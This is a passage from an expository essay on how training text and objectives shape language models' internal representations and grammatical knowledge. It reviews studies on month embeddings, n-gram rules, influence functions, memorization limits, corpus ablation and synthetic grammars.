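Pair counts contain a great deal of information about English, although they were useless for the artificial source with two random bits and their comparison. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case so far that such counts can account for a feature inside a language model. Its main example is the months of the year, whose representations form a circle in several language models.

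### Why the months form a circle

Two words co-occur when they appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 places apart in English Wikipedia, with more weight for closer pairs, and measured how far each pair departs from chance:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that a randomly chosen pair consists of words i and j, and Pᵢ is the overall probability of word i. Suppose "December" and "January" each have a probability of one in a thousand. By chance, they would form one pair in a million. If they actually form two in a million, M is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The pointwise mutual information, which Word2vec's vectors approximate, is almost the same at ln 2, or 0.69.

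Now put the values for all twelve months into a table. If the value depends only on the interval between two months, then April and June have the same value as November and January, and each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. Such a table is called circulant. The four seasons give one small enough to work through by hand, with invented values of 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposites:

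| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Word-embedding methods such as Word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word, in effect find the leading eigenvectors of the table for the whole vocabulary. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the table, is only scaled by some factor. For the seasons, (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with a factor of 2, but it does not distinguish the seasons because it gives them all the same value. The next two, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both have a factor of 0.8 and are the values of a cosine and a sine at quarter turns. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which is a circle in the right order.

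Twelve months work the same way but allow faster waves too, with two or more cycles a year. On Wikipedia, the values for months fall roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The theory then gives the wave with n cycles a year an amplitude proportional to

1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ, measured in half-years, is larger if the values fall more slowly. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first. The slowest wave therefore dominates and produces the circle, while the next one bends it into a saddle.

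Karkada and colleagues found this shape both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model, for prompts like "The month of the year is January". They also found the open curve that the same reasoning predicts for the years from 1700 to 2020. Some departures from the ideal shapes also come from the text. The curve for years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length, and "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb. Other departures come from tokenization. Gemma's activations are similar for years that end in the same digit, because each digit is a separate token.

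### Deleting the months' own statistics

The circle might come simply from passages that mention several months together. To test this, Karkada and colleagues took the Wikipedia table for 25,000 words and set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for words that co-occur only by chance. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the values that the researchers had deleted. (They left "May" out when choosing the axes.)

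Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". The vectors for "December" and "January" must both be close to those of winter words, so they are close to each other even if the table records no link between the two months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

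The time of year thus acts as a hidden variable that affects many words at once. As the number of seasonal words grows, the eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow in proportion, but deleting the months' statistics still changes at most 12 × 12 entries. Compression also helps preserve the seasonal pattern, because an embedding with only 1,000 dimensions has to keep the patterns that run through the whole vocabulary. An embedding with as many dimensions as there are words could instead reproduce the zeros left by the deletion.

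The circle can therefore be computed from corpus statistics, though it is not a copy of anything in the text. The statistics are simple, since the pair counts ignore word order. One can even calculate the embeddings directly from the table of counts, without training a network.

It is less clear whether the data and objective uniquely determine the circle. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, and only the inner products between the two kinds affect the loss. The vectors can therefore be transformed without changing the loss, just as in a transformer without layers. Such a transformation can stretch the circle into an ellipse, though the months stay in order. Karkada and colleagues get a circle by assuming that training starts from random vectors that keep the two sets in balance. The training text accounts for the order of the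 months, but the exact shape they form also depends on the starting vectors.

The counts explain more than I expected. They account for why the months lie on a loop, and they predict the relative sizes of its waves. They don't show what a language model does with the loop. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that models use such loops to answer questions like "What is five months after November?" Researchers could learn this only by studying the models.

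The proofs apply to word embeddings but not to transformers. The match with Gemma makes a common origin likely, but Karkada and colleagues edited a table of counts rather than training a language model without the month pairs. Their theory also doesn't account for context. When the input is only the word "May", Gemma's activation stays off the circle at every layer. In "The month of the year is May", the activation moves onto the circle through the layers, which a fixed vector cannot do.

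This limit is serious for grammar. An extension of the theory covers properties with two values, such as singular and plural, so it could explain why plural nouns share a direction. But the fixed vector for "cabinet" is the same after "The key to the" as after "The keys to the", so it cannot encode whether the subject is singular or plural, which the verb has to match.

### Predicting a model from counts of word sequences

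Counts of longer sequences take some context into account. An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 before it. In Trott's example from *How a model got its weights*, the probability of "iguana" after "that" is the count of "that iguana" divided by the count of "that". Longer contexts are more informative but rarer, so a practical model needs a way to ignore some of the words.

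Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built rules that predict the next token from the last few tokens, each of which is kept, dropped or replaced with a wildcard. After "The keys to the cabinet", one rule keeps "keys", replaces the next three words with wildcards, and counts what follows every such sequence in the training text. It would probably give "are" a higher probability than "is". Another rule keeps only "cabinet" and would probably do the reverse. With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 different rules.

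Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. On new stories, he compared the transformer's most probable next token with the one that the rules gave:

| Rules allowed | Same top token |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule: use the longest recent sequence found in the training text | 56.7% |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken run of recent tokens | 65.6% |
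| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71.1% |
| Best rule that may also use wildcards | 78.0% |

Another way of choosing the best rule raised the last figure, for very simple stories, to 79%. With a larger model on Wikipedia text, it was 68%. Agreement on the top token doesn't mean the other probabilities match.

Nguyen picks the "best" rule by finding the one closest to the transformer's own probabilities, so part of the rise from 57% to 78% must come from having more rules to choose from. He calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because they don't predict which rule will fit. In the agreement example, counting gives the right verb once someone has picked the rule that keeps "keys", but picking that rule amounts to finding the subject, which is the grammatical part of the problem.

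He also trained five models on the same stories in different orders. When all five gave similar predictions, a simple rule usually described them well, even for contexts that were rare in the training text. No single rule could fit all five models when their predictions differed. Those predictions depended partly on the order of the stories, so the text alone did not determine them.

### Stages of learning

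Models resemble n-gram models most closely early in training. Trott describes a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues in which small transformers first matched overall word frequencies, at around step 1,000, and then came closest to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams in turn. Nguyen similarly found that his model's predictions approached the simpler n-gram rules and then moved away from them, while continuing to approach the more complex ones.

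Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this on 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including two non-transformer architectures. For each snapshot, they fitted the model's log-probabilities for words in new sentences using three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. These explained 86% to 98% of the variance at an early peak, depending on the model. The share then dropped, most in the largest models, but it never fell below half after the first steps of training.

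Half the variance is a lot for such simple quantities to explain, but the figure averages over very different words. Nearly any model gives "the" a higher probability than "zoologist", and frequency alone explains that. The choice between "is" and "are", both very common, contributes little to the total. A 5-gram also leaves out any subject more than four words before its verb. A regression could therefore fit most of a model's behaviour and still miss agreement across longer distances.

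The unexplained variance also seems to matter for what models can do. Late in training, the largest models had the most unexplained variance and already outperformed smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the largest models' predictions had come to reflect more complex cues. Some of the unexplained variance may still be statistical, because the regression used nothing longer than 5-grams and measured similarity with fixed word vectors.

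The regularity of the stages does support a reduction to the training objective. Michaelov and colleagues trained three architectures on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onward the models' log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93. They conclude that the prediction task may be the main cause of the stages. The correlation is between outputs, though, and networks with similar outputs can still differ internally.

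### Which training documents matter

N-gram rules can only find text that shares words with the context. Influence functions use the trained model to look for any documents on which a prediction depends. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare, but this would require a separate training run for every document. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

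change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇Lᵢ

Here f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of "are", and N is the number of documents. The gradient ∇Lᵢ describes how the loss on document i changes with each weight. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average loss over the training text, which measure how steeply that loss rises as the weights move from their trained values. Together, ∇Lᵢ and H give the shift in the weights, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the prediction.

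For example, training a model with a single weight θ on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the average of ½(θ − x)² sets θ to their average, 3. The gradient for 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1, so the estimated effect of removing 6 is −3/3 = −1, which would lower θ to 2. The correct value is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. With a thousand numbers instead of three, the estimate would be off by only a thousandth of the true effect.

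For a language model with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) approximated H for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model.

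Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions such as (7 − 4) × 7, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that ranked lower.

The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to show a method instead. Documents that explained how to calculate the slope of a line, in formulas or code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly did not share influential documents in this way.

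So a model can depend on its training text without retrieving an answer from it. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they ranked only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models may have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and I agree. They also computed influence only through the blocks of neurons and treated attention as fixed, which would be a larger limitation in a study of grammatical agreement.

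### Sentences that support a grammatical preference

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the method to grammar. They trained five small transformers on Wikipedia and ranked every training sentence by how much it supported the models' preference for grammatical sentences in 15 constructions from BLiMP. They then used hand-written filters to separate direct evidence (sentences that contain the construction) from the rest.

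Most of the influential sentences were indirect evidence. Among the top 60,000 for each construction, the median share of direct evidence was 5.7%. The highest share, 34%, was for agreement across a distracting noun, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". For the test pair "this sketch" and "this sketches", the indirect evidence for the correct choice included "It is not positioned to compete with those products", in which "those" agrees with "products", a noun outside the filter's list.

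Shared vocabulary does not explain the ranking. The influential indirect sentences were only slightly closer in wording to the test sentences than random sentences of the same length were, but they met the filters' structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often. When Dai and colleagues retrained the models without these sentences, accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences. The largest drops were generally in constructions the models had barely learned, where a preference may rest on fragile surface patterns.

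Constructions of the same broad type, such as two kinds of agreement, shared 11.7% of their indirect evidence on average, compared with 5.8% for constructions of different types. A model's knowledge of one construction seems to come from many sentences that use related ones. This knowledge comes from the text, but it would be hard to reduce it to counts of the construction itself.

### How far to trust influence estimates

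The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss where H is invertible. Training of large models usually stops before that point, and the usual fixes change what the formula estimates. The result is closer to the effect of slightly changing a document's weight in the loss than to the effect of retraining without the document. The effect of removing a document can also vary between training runs.

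In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked the estimates against cases where they knew which sentences mattered. For each of four constructions, they trained one model on the full text and another on the text without the sentences containing that construction. They then selected test cases that only the first model got right, and counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence were among the sentences removed for the second model.

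The best of three versions of the method scored up to 86% for quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars", but at most 51% for words that need a negation, such as "anymore", and 30% for reflexives, such as "himself". A keyword search scored 100% on reflexives because the two sentences in each test pair differ only in that word. For facts, influence functions scored at most 35%.

Many of the misses were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly support "The boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23". Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to a scaling step that gives too much weight to a name in a very short sentence.

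Redundancy causes a deeper problem, because removing one sentence may change nothing if thousands of others contain the same information, even if removing them all would destroy the ability. The months show this on a larger scale, since their circular arrangement remained after every direct link between them was removed. A prediction that no single document influences much may still depend on many documents across the corpus, so low influence scores are poor evidence that a representation goes beyond the training data.

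### What a model can store

A model that stored its whole training text could predict that text without representing any grammar. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can store in *How much do language models memorize?* by training GPT-style transformers on random data, which contain no patterns to learn. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. They found that models trained on real text memorise until they reach this capacity, then memorise less of particular passages and begin to generalise.

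The figure depends on what a model has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits for random labels in another family of transformers.

Even by the highest estimate, a model has too little capacity to store a large corpus. The largest model in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues has roughly 350 million weights and read 5.6 billion tokens, so it could store about 0.22 bits per token. To reproduce a text exactly, a model must store whatever it cannot predict. Nguyen's transformer had an average loss of 1.11, or 1.6 bits per token, on new children's stories. By this rough calculation, the Sindlinger model could store at most about a seventh of its training text if that text were as easy to predict as those stories, and less if it were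 ordinary prose.

Millière and Buckner use the limit on how much language models can memorise to distinguish them from "Blockhead", a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Blockhead holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Language models don't have the capacity to store such a database.

Language models produce new text, as Padmakumar and colleagues confirmed in 2025, but this is weak evidence of grammar, because a bigram model, which chooses each word using only the previous one, can do the same. For example, a bigram model trained only on "the keys to the car are lost" and "the door to the cabinet is open" can produce "the keys to the cabinet is open". This sentence is new, although each pair of neighbouring words comes from the training text. It is also ungrammatical, because the model chose the verb using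 only "cabinet" and ignored the subject, "keys". We need to explain why large language models usually get the verb right in new sentences.

Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who accepts that models produce new text but holds that they only interpolate, doing well only on cases similar enough to their training examples. For subject-verb agreement, this claim depends on what counts as similar. "The keys to the cabinet" shares more words with "The key to the cabinet" than with "The paintings in the hall", but it takes a plural verb, as "The paintings in the hall" does. A model that treats the two plural phrases as more similar must already be sensitive to the number of the subject.

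## Experiments that change the training text or the objective

Corpus ablation tests whether a model needs examples of a construction to learn it. Researchers delete every sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are" from the corpus and train a new model on the rest. If the new model starts from the same random weights as the old one, reads the remaining text in the same order and has the same objective, any difference between the two must come from the deleted sentences. If the new model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", it has learned agreement from other text. Researchers can test the objective in the same way, by keeping the text and changing the loss function.

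Retraining a model with different text or a different objective is the most direct way to test where a feature comes from. Probes and interventions examine a model after training, and influence functions only estimate what retraining would show. But retraining takes a lot of computation. To check their influence estimates, Dai and colleagues trained 270 models of 67 million weights each, which took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors. Most models in this research are therefore small, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to large ones. Dai and colleagues cite Khaddaj and colleagues, who found that training data affected small and large models in correlated ways, and Grosse and colleagues, who found that the text that most influenced larger models shared fewer words with the test sentences.

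Most of these studies also compare only the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences, so they can show that the model learned something from a given text but not which internal state encodes it.

### A construction the model has never read

English normally puts a number before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days". It also allows "a beautiful five days", which reverses that order and uses "a" with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether a model can learn this construction from training text that contains no examples of it.

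They used BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words, which is closer to what a person hears and reads while growing up than a commercial model's corpus is. They detected 2,448 examples, in about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained 12-layer transformers on the full corpus and on a version without these examples. In the second version, they repeated other sentences until it had as many tokens as the first.

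The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that do not occur in BabyLM. A model got a phrase right only if it scored it above all four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would succeed one time in 16. The score for a phrase C was

(1/|C|) log [ p(C | preceding words) / p₀(C) ]

where |C| is the number of tokens in the phrase, p is the model's probability and p₀ is the probability that word frequencies alone would give. Dividing by p₀ matters because deleting sentences changes how common their words are, and a model might otherwise seem to have lost a construction when it had only seen "whopping" less often.

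| Training text | Correct on "a beautiful five days" |
|---|---|
| Full corpus | about 70% |
| All detected examples deleted | 47% |
| Examples replaced with the order "five beautiful a days" | about 43% |
| Full corpus, but a model of two- or four-word sequences | 0% |
| Guessing | 6.25% |

Deleting the examples lowered the score by 23 percentage points, so they clearly help, but the model kept most of the ability. Even Llama 2 7B, which is much larger and was trained on far more text, scored only 83%.

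The models in the third row were trained on text that had the wrong order wherever the right one had stood. They still did better on the right order, which was absent from their training text, than on the wrong one, where they scored 37%. So something in the rest of the English they were trained on favours "a beautiful five days".

The deletion might have missed some examples, since the search pattern found 17 of 18 in a final check by hand. Misra and Mahowald therefore replaced 300 of the detected examples with versions in a wrong order, to test whether a model could learn anything from that many stray instances. The results hardly changed, so a few hundred overlooked examples are unlikely to explain the 47%.

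### Abstraction or leftover evidence

A sceptic could reply that the deleted construction was still present in pieces. Misra and Mahowald tested this by removing other patterns as well:

- Phrases like "the beautiful five days", of which there were 15,781, made almost no difference.
- Phrases that treat a plural measure as one unit, such as "a few days" or "Five miles is a long way to go", mattered much more. Without these 62,744 cases, the models gave unseen examples of the construction a probability 36.5% lower on average.
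- Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do. Removing enough text to make the two equally common also had a large effect.

Deleting as many utterances at random as were removed in the last of these conditions did less harm than either of the two effective removals, so the loss of text alone does not explain the results. The removals had less effect when the training text also included the construction itself.

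The last pattern is shallow, and a model of four-word sequences was sensitive to it too. It helps a model reject "a five beautiful days" and "a five days", where a number comes straight after "a", but not "a beautiful days", which starts like the correct phrase, "a beautiful five days". Learning that "a" can go with "days" only if a number stands between them requires something like the measure pattern. Removing that pattern had no such effect on the four-word model.

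So the knowledge comes from evidence left in the training text, but this does not rule out abstraction. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) points out that learning from indirect evidence requires an inference. A learner can use "a few days" as evidence about "a beautiful five days" only if it treats "few" and "beautiful five" as filling similar places. The experiments can measure how far such inferences reach.

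Varied examples seem to help models generalize further. Misra and Mahowald divided the 2,448 examples into halves, one with many different words in each position and one with few. Models trained on the varied half gave new examples higher scores, except when only the numbers varied. Merely storing phrases would not easily explain this difference, since each half had 1,224 examples, unless the new examples happened to resemble more of the phrases in the varied half.

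### Fifteen constructions and their limits

A result from one rare construction might not hold for others. In 2024, Patil and colleagues applied corpus ablation to 15 BLiMP constructions, using eight-layer transformers trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. Dai and colleagues later studied the same constructions with the same corpus, filters and model design. For each construction, Patil and colleagues removed every sentence that a filter identified as direct evidence and trained again. Accuracy generally fell only modestly.

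How impressive this is depends on the filter. For some constructions, the filter removes sentences by their structure, so a model that succeeds must have learned from sentences with a different structure. For others, such as the agreement in "this sketch", it removes only instances that contain nouns from the benchmark. A model could then learn from "this house" that "this" takes a singular noun, and would only need to know that "sketch" is singular. It would still be generalising, but from one word to another within a familiar pattern.

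Dai and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, retraining without indirect evidence. In the five cases with enough direct evidence to compare, deleting the 60,000 most influential indirect sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, impaired learning more than deleting 60,000 sentences of direct evidence. The comparison is uneven because they chose the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random, but it does show that sentences without a construction can matter a great deal to learning it.

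The damage was also largely specific to the construction whose indirect evidence was removed. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 percentage points, whereas removing another construction's lowered it by 0.3. Removing one construction's indirect evidence affected accuracy on others of the same broad type by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for unrelated ones. Patil and colleagues, who removed direct evidence, had found no such link between related constructions. If models memorised each construction as a separate list of patterns, removing the indirect evidence for one would probably not lower accuracy on another.

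High accuracy on a benchmark can still depend heavily on a small part of the training text, and the score alone does not reveal this. The models were right 82% of the time on sentences in which "only" permits a word such as "ever". Removing the indirect evidence, which made up a fortieth of the text, lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did.

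Dai and colleagues also cite *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* as an example of weak generalisation, along with three studies in which models failed to generalise on some constructions. One of these three, by Howitt and colleagues, concerns filler-gap sentences such as "I know who the man liked". Indirect evidence is therefore enough for some parts of grammar but not others, at least in models of this size.

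### Learning what not to say

Exceptions to rules are harder to learn, because the text never marks a sentence as wrong. We can say "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". A learner can't tell that this passive is wrong just from never seeing it, since English speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which hardly ever occurs either. The exceptions also differ between languages. Kinyarwanda allows a passive of "have", which English usually doesn't.

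In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2026) studied how language models learn which verbs can be made passive. They trained transformers with 117 million weights on 100 million words of web text and measured each verb's "passive drop", the amount by which the log-probability of a passive sentence falls below that of its active counterpart. Across 28 verbs, the models' passive drops correlated at 0.91 with English speakers' ratings, compared with 0.68 for counts of three-word sequences. On an older, noisier set of ratings for 475 verbs, the models' correlation was only 0.42, so they had not learned the whole pattern.

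One explanation is that learners compare how often a verb appears in the active and in the passive. In the corpus, "last" had 723 transitive active uses and four passive ones, a ratio of about 181 to one. "Drop" had 3,279 and 1,146, a ratio of less than three to one. Leong and Linzen gave "drop" the same ratio as "last" by deleting 1,128 of its passives and 26 of its actives, then trained five new models. They did this for 12 pairs, each with an ordinary verb and an exceptional one. The ordinary verb's passive drop rose by 2 to 4 points in every pair, while the passive drop of verbs they had not altered did not change significantly.

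This is among the cleanest causal results in the field. Changing roughly a thousand sentences in a corpus of 100 million words altered how the model treated one verb. But the change seldom made the ordinary verb as resistant to the passive as the exceptional one. The model's judgment therefore depends only partly on the ratio of active to passive uses.

Another possible explanation is that verbs form passives more readily when they describe an action that affects something, as "drop" does and "last" does not. To change a verb's apparent meaning, Leong and Linzen replaced ordinary verbs with exceptional ones in active sentences, so that a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. When they did this to 70% of a verb's transitive active uses, its passive drop fell by 2.53 points on average. The effect was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last". Only 13% of all uses of "last" were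 transitive and active, so most of its contexts did not change.

In another experiment, Leong and Linzen added to the training text up to 2,000 sentences, written by GPT-4o, that used an invented verb only in the active voice. The more often the verb appeared, the worse the models rated its passive, as the frequency explanation predicts. Leong and Linzen also varied whether the verb's object was strongly affected. They predicted that affected objects would make the passive more acceptable, but the drop in acceptability from active to passive was slightly larger for those objects (p = 0.049). They count this as support for the role of meaning, but the effect is the opposite of what they predicted, so the support rests on the experiment with the transplanted verbs.

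Neither factor accounts for the full difference between "drop" and "last". Leong and Linzen suggest that models may also learn from competing phrases in the training text. A reader who often sees "Two hours were required for the meeting" may infer that people don't say "by the meeting" here. Corpus ablation can show that a simple statistic is insufficient, but it then usually points to a more complex one.

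### Text with a known structure

Filtering cannot remove all the structure from natural text. The alternative is to generate text by machine, with a structure chosen in advance. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) did this in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* to find out why certain mechanisms appear in nearly every language model.

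The best known of these is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Anna Smith" appeared earlier in the text, then at the next "Anna" the head attends to "Smith" and makes it more likely to come next. The second is the function vector, an activation that summarises what a set of examples has in common and has a similar effect to the examples when researchers insert it elsewhere. The third is the Hydra effect, in which later parts of the model make up for some of the loss when researchers disable an earlier part. This is another reason why erasure can understate what a model relies on.

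Rohweder and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on two artificial languages. In the flat one, the probability of each token depends only on the few tokens before it. In the other, a grammar divides a document into segments, the segments into sentences, and the sentences into subjects, verbs and objects, then replaces these with tokens. Both languages have a few common words and many rare ones, as English does. The model trained on the flat language developed none of the three mechanisms, while the one trained on the grammar developed all of them. Its induction heads appeared at about step 6,000, and its curve resembled that of OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural text.

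Rohweder and colleagues wrote the grammar, so they also knew the correct tree for every sentence. A structural probe like Hewitt and Manning's recovered about 90% of the trees' links from layers 5 to 10. By about step 4,000 the model already gave most of its probability to tokens that the grammar allowed, but the probe could recover the trees only later. The same architecture and objective led to different mechanisms because the text was different, so an account that cites only "next-token prediction" is incomplete.

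It is less certain that hierarchy was that ingredient. In the flat language, nothing beyond a short window helps to predict the next token, so a model has no use for an induction head. In the hierarchical language, each document also has its own set of common words, so earlier text does help. Rohweder and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with closer controls. Each sequence had several segments, and the last token of a segment depended on a hidden value for that segment and another for the whole sequence. The flat version averaged over the sequence's value and kept everything else. Again the mechanisms were far stronger with both levels present, though the Hydra effect was clear only when the researchers disabled single heads. But this control removes the hierarchy and also makes earlier segments useless for prediction, so it would be valuable to test a flat language with long-distance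 dependencies too.

### The same text with a different objective

Futrell and Mahowald imagined a learner that had never read a question like "Is the man who is tall happy?" and concluded that the text could not determine which rule for forming questions it would adopt. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers without such questions and varied the objective.

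The training examples were statements and questions such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules can produce this question. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The networks were then tested on statements like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The first rule, which follows the structure of the sentence, gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" The second, which follows word order, gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" In training, the networks had copied such statements but never turned them into questions.

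Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives:

| Objective | What the network has to predict |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every token of the statement and the question |
| Prefix language modelling | Every token of the question, given the statement |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The same, with a separate part of the network to read the statement |
| Classification | Only the auxiliary that begins the question |
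| Cloze completion | The auxiliaries, which are blanked out of the question |

The example above has 21 tokens, counting the full stop, the question mark and a marker indicating that a question should follow. Language modelling sums the loss over all 21 tokens, while prefix language modelling sums it over only the ten that make up the question. If the network reads from left to right in both cases, the two objectives differ only in which tokens count towards the loss.

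Nearly all the networks were close to perfect on new sentences like those in their training data. On the test sentences, language modelling averaged 76% over five runs. After a search through different model sizes, the best result for any other objective was 60%, for prefix language modelling with 12 layers. Only language modelling did well on all four other tasks, which included German questions and verb agreement, though the left-to-right version of prefix language modelling matched it on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones.

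The objective therefore affects which rule a network adopts, even when the text is the same and every objective leads to the right answers on familiar sentences. Predicting the words of the statement tends to push the network towards the structural rule, even though this task does not involve forming the question. This is evidence against treating the objective as a neutral way to extract what is in the data. It is also evidence against the idea that next-word prediction encourages only shallow patterns, since it was the objective most likely to produce the structural rule.

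An older kind of recurrent network showed the same pattern, learning the structural rule for English questions from language modelling but not from the sequence-to-sequence objective. Earlier studies had used the sequence-to-sequence objective, which may explain why they concluded that such networks do not generalise by structure.

Ahuja and colleagues explain the effect by simplicity. If a network has to predict only the first auxiliary, "take the first one" is a short rule. If it has to predict every word, a grammar of phrases can serve for all the dependencies at once, whereas a rule based on word order has to handle each separately. They tested this for verb agreement with Bayes' rule:

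p(grammar | text) ∝ p(text | grammar) × p(grammar)

The first factor on the right is higher for grammars that fit the text closely, and the second is higher for simpler grammars. The grammar with phrases usually scored higher overall. In one case the word-order grammar scored higher, and the transformers trained on that text failed to generalise by structure. On this account, the missing questions leave the choice of grammar open, but the rest of the text affects it by determining which grammar is simplest overall. The evidence is a correlation over a few artificial datasets, so it supports the explanation but doesn't establish it.

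### Two rules in one network

Scores varied widely around the average of 76%. Ahuja and colleagues gave the language models the same text, objective and architecture, and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. For every task, some models reached 100% while others scored lower. Training time also mattered, because the networks answered familiar sentences perfectly long before they generalised. In these experiments, the data and objective did not uniquely determine even the rule a network followed on new sentences, let alone its internal states. Mathematical results on uniqueness do not apply here because they concern networks that make the same predictions on every input.

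Ahuja and colleagues also took a language model after 15,000 training steps, when it followed the structural rule on 30% of test sentences, and searched for attention heads they could switch off without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads left a network that followed the structural rule every time. Switching off another set left a network that never followed it but still answered familiar questions correctly. The full model therefore contained both rules, and its behaviour was a mix of the two.

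The search for the structural network used 100 test sentences, so it might have created the rule by selecting heads that gave the right answers on those sentences. This is less likely because the same searches failed in networks with random weights. Both smaller networks could be found for most of training, even after the full model mostly followed the structural rule. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 questions that fit only the structural rule to the training data, the full model soon generalised perfectly, and the searches found no word-order network.

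The training text therefore determines how many rules a network keeps. Ambiguous text allowed two rules, and a modest number of clear examples eliminated one. Web text contains many clear examples of common constructions, so large models may be less likely than these small ones to keep more than one rule for the core of English grammar. They could well keep several at once for rare constructions, and testing only their answers would not reveal this.

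### How an agreement circuit forms

The studies above used artificial sentences or small corpora. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) instead tracked subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", during the training of ordinary language models. They studied ten runs of Pythia with 410 million weights, each with a different random seed, and one run with a billion weights. They looked for the circuit for agreement, meaning the neurons and attention heads that together produce the right verb.

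A model passed a test pair only if it preferred "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, every model passed fewer than 2% of the pairs because it always preferred the singular. At step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and the lowest scored 88.5%. Training lasted 143,000 steps, so these models learned agreement within the first 2% of it. By the end, their median accuracy had fallen to 91.7%.

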